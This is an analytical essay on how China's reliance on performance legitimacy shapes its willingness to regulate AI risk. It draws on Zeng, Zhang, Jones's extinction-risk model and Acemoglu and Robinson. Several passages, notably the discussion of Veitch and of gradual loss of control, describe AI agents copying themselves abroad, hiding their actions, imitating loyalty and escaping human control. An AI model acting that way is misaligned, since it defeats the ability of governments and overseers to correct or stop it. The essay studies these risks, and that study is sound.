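# How Regime Legitimacy Needs Shape a State's Tolerance for AI Risk Regulation

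## What performance legitimacy is and why it could shape AI rules

Performance legitimacy is legitimacy based on results, such as economic growth, public order and working public services, rather than on elections, law, ideology or tradition. Political scientists use the term most often about China, which the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without a competitive national election. Living standards have risen greatly under the Party since the market reforms of the late 1970s, and many scholars think this record explains much of the public's acceptance of its rule.

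Artificial intelligence could help or damage the record of a government whose legitimacy depends on results. It may supply growth that a slowing economy badly needs, but it may also put millions of people out of work or, in the worst case, escape human control. Such a government therefore has reason both to promote the technology and to restrain it, and it is not obvious which reason is stronger.

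### Legitimacy, support and obedience

Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that a government has a right to rule. In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, the political scientist Elizabeth Perry suggests testing for it by asking whether citizens who dislike a regime's policies or personnel still feel morally obliged to accept its authority. Legitimacy differs from approval, because people can like a government's leaders and programmes without believing it has a right to rule.

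The German sociologist Max Weber, whose work still frames the subject, named three grounds on which people accept rule: tradition, devotion to a charismatic leader, and impersonal law and procedure. Perry reads Weber as trying to explain why some regimes keep their people's acceptance even when they perform poorly. On that reading, support that comes only from good results is not legitimacy. Perry also thinks none of Weber's grounds fits China today. The revolution of 1911 ended the imperial tradition, Mao Zedong's death in 1976 ended charismatic rule, and law has never outranked the ruler.

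Fear also makes it harder to tell whether people consider a regime legitimate. Johannes Gerschewski, in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, sorts people by what they believe and how they behave. True believers think the regime is rightful and act accordingly. Others think it is wrongful but act as if they revered it, as the political scientist Lisa Wedeen found Syrians doing under Hafiz al-Asad. Their behaviour supports the regime, but they grant it no legitimacy. Gerschewski admits that careerists, who have no strong view and go along, are a borderline case between the two. All three groups look alike at a rally and may give pollsters the same answer, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that show very high support for China's government.

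A government's own account of its right to rule, called a legitimation claim, may differ from the reasons people actually accept its rule. In 2015 Wang Qishan, who then ran the Party's anti-corruption campaign, told foreign dignitaries that the Party's legitimacy came from history and rested on the will and choice of the people. Perry points out that Wang did not mention growth. Gerschewski suggests comparing what people expect of a good political order, what the regime claims, and what people believe about the regime. Gerschewski would conclude that people see an autocracy as legitimate only if all three converge.

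### Can results give a right to rule?

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao revised Weber's list to include performance. Jinghan Zeng (2014), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Capacity to Rule*, quotes Zhao's definitions from a 2009 article. A state has ideological legitimacy when a value system, whether tradition, religion or political philosophy, justifies its rule. It has performance legitimacy when its economic or moral record and its ability to defend its territory justify its rule. Legal-electoral legitimacy requires that the law bind everyone, including the elite, and that the people regularly elect their top leaders. Zhao's 2026 book, *Politics of Legitimacy*, uses the broader label "procedural" for this last type and describes performance as the state's capacity to provide public goods. All three are ideal types, and real states mix them.

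Zhao's 2009 article also made a much stronger claim, that performance was the sole source of legitimacy in China. Zeng disputes this, arguing that growth affects people's view of the government only through how people perceive that growth, which the Party strongly influences. If growth were the only source of legitimacy, the 2008 financial crisis should have weakened the Party. Drawing on work by Heike Holbig, Zeng argues that the Party came out stronger because state media contrasted China's handling of the crisis with the damage in other countries. This is good evidence that performance is not the sole source of legitimacy, but weaker evidence that it matters little, since the media were promoting the government's performance.

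Some scholars would drop the term. The political scientist Bruce Gilley objects that legitimacy is already a moral judgement about the common good, so "performance legitimacy" is either a contradiction or a redundancy. Zeng keeps the term because Zeng finds the alternatives worse, and Zeng's own material suggests a partial answer to both Gilley and Perry. *Minben*, an old Confucian idea that Party leaders still invoke, treats the people's well-being as the foundation of government and judges rulers by how they govern rather than by how they took power. For someone who holds that view, good results are evidence that the ruler deserves to rule, not just a reason to be satisfied. Definitions can't settle how many Chinese citizens think this way, or how long they would go on accepting the Party through a bad decade.

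### Huntington's dilemma

Failure can threaten a government that relies on results, and the American political scientist Samuel Huntington thought success could too. In *Democracy's Third Wave*, Huntington (1991) argued that authoritarian regimes of the 1970s and 1980s came to depend on performance because democratic values had spread so widely, and that economic and sometimes military failure then left them vulnerable. Elected governments are better protected because voters blame the people in office instead of the system, and voting those people out helps to renew the system.

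Support for democracy can survive poor economic performance, as it did in Spain. According to Huntington's *The Third Wave*, unemployment averaged about 3% and the economy grew by about 7% a year in the last years of Franco's dictatorship. In the first years of democracy, unemployment climbed to 20% and growth fell below 2%. Spaniards lost faith in their government and voted in another in 1982, yet the share who called democracy the best system for Spain rose from 77% in 1978 to 85% in 1983. A party that cannot lose an election has no comparable way to separate its own failures from those of the system it runs.

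Economic success also creates problems for a regime, because people used to rising incomes expect them to keep rising, and because growth creates an educated, urban public that wants things other than growth. Huntington called this the "performance dilemma", in which, as Zeng summarises it, the regime's legitimacy suffers whether or not it delivers. China faced a version of this in the late 1980s, when, Huntington recounts, rapid growth led students, intellectuals and the urban middle class to demand political reform. The leadership responded with a theory that a country at China's stage of development needed authoritarian rule, and then, in June 1989, with violence.

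Zhao stresses the risk of failure, calling performance legitimacy "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises" (quoted in The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy*). The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* describes a related trap, in which policies that modernise a country earn its government credit for performance but wear away the traditional values that also make people readier to accept that government. Scholars inside China have also worried about the problem. Zeng examined 125 Chinese articles on legitimacy from 2008 to 2012 and found that 21% of the writers thought China was in a performance dilemma or soon would be.

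### Growth and stability can conflict

"Performance" covers at least two results, growth and stability, which a government may not be able to achieve together. Growth means more output and higher incomes. Stability, in Chinese official usage, means the absence of protest, mass unemployment and organised challenge to Party rule. Most of the time the two help each other, because an economy cannot grow fast amid disorder and rising incomes give people less cause to protest. But growth in China also brought inequality, corruption and smog, and Zeng found that Chinese scholars counted inequality and corruption among the main threats to the Party's legitimacy. Similarly, a factory that replaces its workers with machines raises both output and unemployment.

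AI could do this across a whole economy. Zeng (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* that AI's overall effect on Party rule would depend on how it affected three sources of legitimacy: growth, stability and ideology.

Zeng saw AI as a way for the leadership to offset a slowing economy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for an AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. Zhao worried about concrete promises like these.

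AI's effect on stability was harder to predict. AI strengthens surveillance, which helps the police keep order, but it also threatens jobs. Zeng cited a McKinsey forecast that up to 100 million Chinese workers, about 12% of the workforce, would have to change occupation by 2030. The forecast is old, so its exact figure deserves little weight. Zeng also cited a point by the Chinese scholar Gao Qiqi that has held up better. Gao observed that governments have long experience with unemployed manual workers but very little with unemployed professionals, who may be much harder to placate.

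The ideological argument is the most speculative. Very capable AI might make central planning work, or produce such abundance that communism no longer sounded utopian. Zeng thought this unlikely, but noted that even talking about it had propaganda value for the Party.

Zeng was writing mainly about narrow systems such as facial recognition, and the article covers how AI will affect the Party's rule rather than how the Party will respond. Leaders would regulate AI to protect that rule only if they foresaw the danger, believed that regulation would reduce it, and thought the reduction worth the drawbacks.

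### What there is to explain

A government makes several decisions about AI rules, and it may be strict on one and lax on another. It decides whether to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), for example by delaying their release or capping the computing power used to train them. It also decides whether to sign safety agreements with other countries, whether to keep them, and what "safe" means.

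Under one approach, control-oriented safety, AI is safe if its outputs, users and developers stay under the direction of the state or of human operators. A ban on chatbots that criticise the Party fits this approach. Such a ban can be very strict and still do nothing about loss of control, where an AI system acts against human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. The two concerns overlap, since a state that wants to stay in charge should also want to be able to shut AI systems down, but censoring a model's answers doesn't provide that ability.

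Three Chinese bodies matter most for what follows. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning ministry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and has written most of the country's AI rules. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. These bodies can be rivals, but they do not divide simply into supporters and opponents of AI. Zeng records that the NDRC and the CAC were among four bodies that jointly issued a plan to promote AI in 2016.

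### An illustration: when would a ruler restrict AI?

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show where people disagree. Imagine a ruler who cares only about staying in power and is considering a rule that would slow frontier AI. The ruler adopts it when

p × r × d > c

In the restriction condition, p is the chance of a serious AI event without the rule, and r is the share of that chance the rule removes. If the event happens, the ruler's chance of staying in power falls by d percentage points. The rule also slows growth, which reduces the ruler's chance of staying in power by c percentage points. The condition is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented, not estimates for China or anywhere else.

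Suppose p is 10%, r is 50%, d is 30 points and c is 1 point. With no rule, the ruler faces a 10% chance of losing 30 points, an expected loss of 3 points. The rule halves that chance, which reduces the expected loss by 1.5 points. The ruler loses only 1 point by imposing the rule, so the ruler restricts.

If rival countries keep developing AI without limits, a dangerous system built abroad could still cause the event, so the rule removes only 20% of the risk instead of half. The saving drops to 10% × 20% × 30, or 0.6 points, against the same cost of 1 point. The ruler therefore does not regulate AI, even though the danger and the ruler's fear of it are unchanged. With these numbers, the break-even value of r, the share of the risk that the rule removes, is one third. A safety agreement might appeal to a ruler who would never act alone, because r rises again if rivals accept limits too.

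Dependence on performance plausibly raises both c, because slower growth hurts such a ruler more, and d, because a disaster is also a failure of performance. If both double, the comparison becomes 3 points against 2, and the ruler makes the same choice as before. So we can't predict from dependence on performance alone whether a government will restrict AI. That depends on whether slower growth or a disaster would hurt the ruler more, and on p and r, which have little to do with legitimacy.

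This calculation simplifies how real governments decide. Slower adoption of AI might save jobs and so offset part of c, and a ruler who can blame a foreign company for the event may face a smaller d. Still, the main views disagree about specific terms. Those who expect governments dependent on growth to resist limits think c is large, while those who expect governments afraid of losing control to restrict AI think d is even larger. Those who put more weight on rivalry, ministries and beliefs about AI dispute r and p, and doubt that any single ruler makes this calculation.

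## The view that governments dependent on growth will resist limits on AI

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, briefly expressed this view in a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Singer said growth matters so much to the Chinese Communist Party's legitimacy that the Party wants to keep AI rules from stalling it or scaring away investment.

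The full argument is that the Party needs growth to keep public support, and that the leadership has chosen AI to replace property and other old sources of growth, which are failing. Because limits on AI would slow growth, the argument goes, the leadership will keep them weak, or write strict ones and leave them unenforced. Only surveys can show whether public support depends on growth, but government plans, laws and economic theory help in assessing the other claims.

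### A weak economy and a chosen replacement

China's government admits that its older sources of growth are in trouble. The national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan at a session that Janes dates to 5–12 March 2026. EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describes demand as "sluggish" and the shift to new growth drivers as "formidable". It also lists real estate, local government debt and small banks as unresolved risks. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, adds that youth unemployment had passed 17% and consumer confidence was falling.

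The Plan contains no single growth target for the five years. Growth was 5% in 2025, and the government promises to keep it "within a reasonable range" and to set a figure each year. The leadership also wants GDP per person to double between 2020 and 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7% a year. The lack of a five-year target doesn't show whether the government depends heavily on growth. A government that did might promise a number, but it might also stay vague to avoid breaking a concrete promise, which was the danger Zhao saw in performance legitimacy.

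AI is a large part of the government's answer. AI Plus, the national programme for spreading AI through the economy and government, is based on the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), completed on 21 August 2025 and published five days later. It covers science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. According to SESEC, the government wants adoption of applications such as AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have become an "intelligent economy and society".

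The Five-Year Plan builds on this programme. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the Plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, another contributor, calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. The planners expect the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. They also want households to consume a larger share of output, so they are not relying on AI alone for growth.

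AI may not deliver the growth that China's leadership expects. Singer points out that AI Plus copies Internet Plus, the mid-2010s campaign that spread mobile payments and delivery apps. Those technologies already worked, and companies mainly needed money to win customers. AI, by contrast, may need years of development before it fits a hospital's procedures, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025. Even if Singer is right, this doesn't undermine the prediction that limits will be weak, because leaders act on the growth they expect.

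### Strict about information, lenient towards industry

Limits can look strict but require little of AI companies. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China combines strict control of information with rules that favour industry, because the Party seeks legitimacy from growth, social stability and nationalism. Zhang disagrees with the many observers who concluded that China was tough on AI after it became one of the first countries to regulate recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots.

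Zhang's main example is the interim measures on generative AI that regulators issued in 2023 after softening an earlier draft. The measures cover only services open to the public in China, so they exempt research laboratories and many companies that build AI for business customers. Providers need approval before launch only if their service could influence public opinion. Much of the rest repeats existing law. For instance, providers must respect intellectual property when they train models, but the measures do not define what counts as a violation. Zhang concludes that the rules give the Chinese public little protection.

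Zhang explains why China still issues AI regulations by borrowing an idea from the legal theorist Richard McAdams, who holds that laws change behaviour partly by conveying information and helping people coordinate. Chinese regulators and courts have wide discretion and answer to their superiors, so companies need to know what the leadership wants. Ministries often send conflicting messages, but a regulation is a more reliable guide because several ministries have to agree on it and the final text shows which side prevailed. When the 2023 rules came out milder than the draft, investors and officials elsewhere could infer that the supporters of AI development had won, and the officials could adjust their enforcement. Zhang concedes that this reassurance is limited because regulators can easily replace interim measures.

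The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, and Zhang thinks this weakens its commitment to regulating them strictly. American controls on chip exports weaken it further. The state would have these reasons for leniency even if the public cared little about growth, so lenient rules alone are poor evidence that the need for legitimacy causes them.

Zhang's account explains why the Party keeps expensive information controls, which a simpler story about growth cannot. When the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI applied to list in Hong Kong, The Star reports, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations. A government that resisted every rule that slowed growth would drop some of them. A more defensible prediction is that the Party resists limits unless they protect another source of its legitimacy. It would then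 resist limits on frontier AI until its leaders saw loss of control over the technology as a threat to their rule.

### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

The saying "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as common in Party circles, supports leniency. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a version of it in the title of an article on the 2023 rules.

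China's leaders routinely tell officials to ensure both development and security, which leaves open what to do when the two conflict. By the saying's logic, a lack of development is itself a security failure. The reasoning is that a country that falls behind in AI will be poorer, more dependent on foreign technology and weaker against its rivals. Anyone who proposes a limit on AI must then show that the limit would prevent a greater danger than falling behind.

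Delay carries risks, but calling them the "greatest" assumes, without showing, that they exceed the risks of going ahead. The saying also does not distinguish between very different kinds of restraint. Keeping AI out of factories for five years and postponing one very powerful model by six months would both count as failing to develop.

The AI Plus targets concern the use of AI rather than the power of the best models. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the planners mention general-purpose AI only as something to explore, and that the government's 2026 work report leaves it out. China could delay its most capable models and still help hospitals and factories adopt the ones it has. If Singer is right that the slow part is fitting AI to each workplace, limits on frontier AI might reduce growth only slightly for several years.

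Supporters of the growth view reply that better models make AI agents more reliable, which speeds up adoption, and that investors might take even a narrow limit as a sign of worse to come. Investors have reason to be nervous. By Zhang's account, the government's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 wiped more than $1 trillion off the companies' market value. If laws work mainly as signals, as Zhang argues, a modest safety rule could do more economic damage than its contents would suggest. The government could reduce that damage by explaining the rule well, so the risk is as much a reason to draft the rule carefully as to have no rule.

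### Jones's model of growth and extinction

How much danger is faster growth worth? The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model to explore the question. A social planner, who gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g but carries a chance δ (delta) of killing everyone. The planner should continue as long as

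δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from running the AI for one more year, and the right side is the extra growth. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. The planner runs the AI until v reaches 10, because 1% × 10 then equals the 10% growth rate. Jones chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and says the risk figures are made up.

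How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, extra consumption loses its value slowly, so v rises slowly. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and humanity faces a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%, and the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts, because 2% × 6 already exceeds 10%.

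In a second version of the model, the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction that the planner would accept:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, consumption can only make people better off up to a limit, so even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk. Longer lives justify much more risk because they directly offset the risk of death.

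Jones also notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra income is worth more to them. If a country had half the consumption per person of the United States, with γ still at 2 and the yearly risk at 1%, its planner would, by Jones's formula, run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction, compared with 4% for the American planner. A poorer country might therefore tolerate more AI risk under any form of government, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing China's leniency to its political system.

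### From a social planner to a ruler

A ruler who cares only about staying in power would compare the chances of keeping it with and without AI, whereas Jones's planner compares welfare.

In an invented example, a ruler has a 70% chance of staying in power without the growth AI brings and a 90% chance with it, and an AI disaster would certainly end the ruler's hold on power. The ruler gains from using AI as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 − 70/90, or about 22%. A more secure ruler, with an 88% chance without AI and the same 90% with it, should accept only about a 2% chance of disaster. The growth view therefore depends on growth making a large difference to the ruler's chance of staying in power, and it makes the most difference to a ruler who is already in trouble. A government in a slump should then take more risks with AI than the same government in a boom.

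Unlike the planner, who cares about every death, the ruler cares about deaths only if they threaten the regime. A ruler may therefore worry less than the planner about accidents that officials could contain. The ruler still has reason to fear extinction, because the ruler would die too. A ruler also has a reason to be more cautious than the planner, because the ruler could lose power to an AI system even if most people survived.

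In Jones's model, impatience has surprisingly little effect on the risk a planner will accept, though people often expect rulers to gamble because they think only a few years ahead. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, a planner who discounts future benefits by about 2% a year accepts a 4.9% chance of extinction. The acceptable risk is 5.1% at a discount rate of 10%, and 3.8% at 20%. The disaster in this version strikes immediately, while the gains from growth build up over many years, so an impatient ruler also cares less about the gains. Impatience clearly favours the gamble only when the growth comes first and the danger later.

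### Would an accident not destroy growth too?

A large AI accident could wreck the economy, so a government that depends on growth should want to prevent one. Zhang accepts part of this objection. She expects China's government to act decisively once an AI danger is clear and present, because failing to act would also damage its legitimacy.

Defenders of the growth view reply that the danger may become clear too late. A strict rule could reduce investment and hiring within a year, while a disaster might come after today's officials have retired, or never. Officials who focus on the short term would therefore have reason to resist the rule. This argument fits individual officials better than the Party, which sets goals for 2035 and expects to rule long after that.

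Defenders also point out that nobody knows the odds of catastrophe. Zhang calls the risks highly speculative and fears that by the time top policymakers see the full harm, they may be unable to reverse it. But uncertainty does not make a risk small. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 4%, a ruler should treat next year's chance as 2%, which in Jones's first example is enough to rule out any use of the AI. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is likely to arrive while there is still time to act.

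China's planners are willing to delay regulation in some industries. In the Five-Year Plan's chapter on emerging industries, they tell officials to explore "trigger-based regulation". Zhang explains in the DigiChina forum that regulators using this approach let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks appear. He adds that they have taken a similar stance towards generative AI. Self-driving cars are an example of the approach. The Star reports that after three university students died in March 2025 in a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode, regulators slowed approvals even though carmakers had begun preparing for mass production. The first serious loss of control over a frontier AI system might harm many more people than a car crash and leave no time to change the rules.

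In January 2026, Xi Jinping spoke as if he saw the problem, telling officials that AI must not "spiral out of control" and that China should anticipate problems and act early. Less than two months later, the legislature adopted the Plan, which calls for exploring trigger-based regulation.

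## The view that governments afraid of losing control will restrict AI

A government that wants above all to stay in power has a reason to restrict AI even if doing so slows growth. It can survive a bad economy for years while it commands the police, the army and the courts, but it might not survive an AI system that escaped its control, helped its opponents organise, or became so much more capable than its officials that it made the real decisions. In the restriction condition, d (the damage to the ruler's hold on power) would be so large that even a small chance of such an event could outweigh a real loss of growth.

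Some reporting suggests that China's leaders think this way. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, reports that the government considers AI crucial to its economy and military but fears that it could destabilise society. Rulers have held back useful technology before because of similar fears.

### Why rulers block useful technology

In the early nineteenth century, the Austrian emperor Francis I rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I (1825–1855). Both rulers gave up economic growth and the tax revenue it would have brought. By 1913, Russia's industrial output per person was about a sixth of Britain's.

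Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, use these cases to explain why rulers turn down growth that would enrich them too. Other things being equal, a ruler should welcome a new technology because it raises tax revenue and makes people more content. But it may also make the ruler easier to remove, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the political replacement effect. Society as a whole would gain, so in principle the winners could pay the ruler to accept the technology, but nobody can credibly promise to keep paying a ruler who has lost power.

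Innovation can weaken a ruler by enriching a rival group, as industry enriched the European middle classes, who used their money to seek political power. It can also make threats harder to locate. A ruler who knows that only two of ten regions are restless can send half the army to each. If new industries change who gains and who loses, any of the ten might rebel, and the ruler can send only a tenth of the army to each. Rulers who have lasted are also good at governing the society they have, and may be worse at governing one that innovation has changed.

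AI could make technology companies powerful, spread discontent to professionals whom the police have never had to watch, and make familiar methods of government obsolete. Of these threats, the one from rich companies is the least certain, because *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) suggests that the AI boom could create elites who defer to the ruler.

### Secure rulers, threatened rulers and foreign rivals

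Acemoglu and Robinson do not expect every ruler to block innovation. In their model, a ruler chooses whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by a. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, which is costly. Let m stand for the ruler's advantage over challengers once the technology is in use, and k for how many times larger that advantage would be without it. The ruler's chances of staying in power are

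- after adopting: ½ + m
- after blocking: ½ + k × m − (a − 1)

Results below 0% count as 0%, and results above 100% as 100%. The last term, *a* − 1, lowers a blocking ruler's chance of staying in power, because citizens can get the technology by installing someone new. Power is worth *a* times as much to a ruler who adopts, since there is more output to tax. The ruler therefore compares *a* times the chance of staying in power after adopting with the chance of staying in power after blocking.

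The table uses invented numbers, with a = 1.1, k = 2, and a value of 100 for holding power under the old technology.

| Ruler | m | Chance of survival: adopt | Chance of survival: block | Value: adopt | Value: block | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces strong rivals | 0 | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 | Adopts |
| Partly secure | 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 77 | 80 | Blocks |
| Very secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 | Adopts |

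A ruler with strong rivals adopts new technology because refusing it makes defeat more likely, and a very secure ruler adopts it because nobody can take advantage of the disruption. Only a partly secure ruler, who faces little competition but could still lose power, blocks it. Acemoglu and Robinson place the Russian and Austrian monarchies in this group. They consider the landed aristocracy in Britain, and in Germany after about 1850, secure enough to let industry grow.

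An outside threat makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose the partly secure ruler's country has an 80% chance of avoiding conquest with the old technology and an 88% chance with the new one. Adopting is now worth 77 × 0.88, or about 68, and blocking is worth 80 × 0.8, or 64, so the ruler adopts. Russia began building railways on a large scale after it lost the Crimean War, and Japan industrialised after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853.

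Rulers are also more likely to block industrialization when they have more to lose. Russian landowners drew large incomes from serf labour, which industry threatened, whereas many British aristocrats had money in trade. Acemoglu and Robinson rightly call their reading of this history speculative, since it is easy to decide after the fact that a ruler who blocked railways must have felt insecure.

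### What the theory predicts for AI

The model's prediction for China depends on how secure the Party is. The Party permits no organised rival, which might make it secure enough to welcome AI. Yet *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that internal Party directives consistently treat social stability as a top concern. That seems closer to the model's partly secure ruler, who blocks AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China also tends to tighten ideological control when it feels technologically strong. This seems to contradict the prediction that secure rulers block less, though a government that is confident about its technology can still be nervous about its people.

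In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler in only mild trouble may fear disruption more than stagnation, so the growth view's prediction that a government in a slump will gamble on AI may not always hold. We can't judge how much trouble China's leaders are in from a slow economy alone.

If AI makes China safer, rivalry with the United States should make the government less willing to restrict it, just as defeat in Crimea made Russia less willing to block railways. But the tsar's generals could send troops by rail wherever they chose, while an AI system that nobody could control might be useless against a foreign enemy and dangerous to its owner.

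Governments can also adopt a technology while limiting who benefits from it. Japan's leaders industrialised while strengthening the central state, and left much of the new industry to the zaibatsu, a few wealthy families who stayed close to the government. A government that followed this example would promote AI through companies it trusted and restrict everyone else. This could protect the ruler from rich rivals and organised opponents without limiting how capable the trusted companies' models became.

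The model leaves out the possibility that humans lose control of the technology. It assumes that new technology always benefits society and that a ruler who falls is replaced by another human ruler, so a ruler who blocks the technology harms the public. If AI could escape everyone's control, a ruler who restricted it for selfish reasons might also protect the public.

### Agents that cannot be punished or made loyal

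In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI threatens authoritarian states in particular, and will make them less secure in the long run even if it helps them watch their citizens. These states keep order largely by threatening punishment, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, does not fear prison. It may also copy itself or move to computers abroad. It cannot feel loyalty to the nation or the Party, although it can imitate loyalty.

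Veitch also thinks that states relying on performance legitimacy join the race to develop AI because they need growth, and that this ties them more closely to the booms and busts of the world economy. If AI does deliver growth, it will do so partly by making human labour less valuable. The state would then have to deal with machines it cannot coerce and a growing number of redundant, disaffected citizens. It could punish human scapegoats, but that would not address the cause.

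Veitch's point about punishment is weaker than it looks, because a state can switch off, delete or retrain an AI system without first getting a confession. The argument is strongest for a system that hides what it is doing or has already copied itself out of reach. Dictators also already deal with imitated loyalty, since many of their officials only pretend to believe. But those officials fear punishment, so a ruler who replaced them with AI would lose one way of controlling subordinates.

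Redundant workers may also be less dangerous to a government than Veitch supposes. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that replacing human labour will concentrate wealth and make power more unequal. A government that no longer needs its workers has less to fear from a strike, though it could still face riots.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives dictators another reason to worry. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. A dictatorship has fewer such obstacles. In the archive.tw transcript *Yuval Noah Harari*, he says the only thing missing is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough. If so, a suspicious dictator could get some protection by keeping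 AI away from important decisions, without slowing frontier model development.

Veitch doubts that any state can control AI and expects competition to draw authoritarian states into it, so doesn't conclude that they will restrict it. In the restriction condition, d is then large but r (the share of the risk that a rule removes) is small, so even a frightened ruler might not regulate AI.

A ruler might also fail to notice the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how people could lose control through many small decisions that each save time or money, until they cannot remove AI from the economy or the army without risking collapse. A government that adopts AI one office at a time may never face a single clear choice like the one Francis I had when he refused a plan for a railway.

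### AI that strengthens the state

AI also gives rulers more control over their people, which is the main evidence against the view that fear will lead them to restrict it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials suppress unrest, and whether police purchases help the companies that make it.

They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that a global news database recorded in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, in each quarter.

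When unrest in a Chinese prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Because something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, which supports the idea that unrest itself led officials to buy the technology.

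It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of the technology and may continue to have more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in prefectures that already had more facial recognition. They found that one extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the policing itself probably mattered. This is the weakest part of the study, because officials chose where to buy the technology and the result misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance in two of the four main versions of the test.

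The companies benefited too. After winning a first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in a similar place came from another public body. Beraja and colleagues caution that most of the products were small advances and that they could not tell whether work on other kinds of AI suffered.

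This is the political replacement effect in reverse, because the technology makes the ruler richer and safer. A rule that slowed the technology would weaken policing as well as growth, so c includes both losses. In the first example of the restriction condition, the rule prevented a loss of 1.5 points for the ruler and caused a loss of 1 point. If weaker policing caused the loss of another point, the ruler would no longer restrict.

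Rulers may gain less than this suggests. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that dissidents are so rare that even accurate systems mostly flag innocent people. If one person in 10,000 is a real threat, a system that is 99% accurate will flag 99 of the 100 threats in a city of a million, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Those mistakes create grievances. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such abuses fed the anger behind the nationwide protests that November.

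They go too far in saying better AI cannot solve this problem. At 99.99% accuracy, the same system would flag only about 100 innocent people, so a ruler troubled by false alarms has good reason to want better models. Greater accuracy would help less with the other problems they raise, that people change their behaviour to avoid detection and that local officials falsify the data.

### Tools and agents

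Defenders of the control view reply that facial recognition is a tool that matches a face to a name, and a police officer decides what to do next. A system that makes its own plans could act against the officer, the ministry and the ruler. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports this distinction by showing that although a government can gain control at its people's expense, both can also lose control at once.

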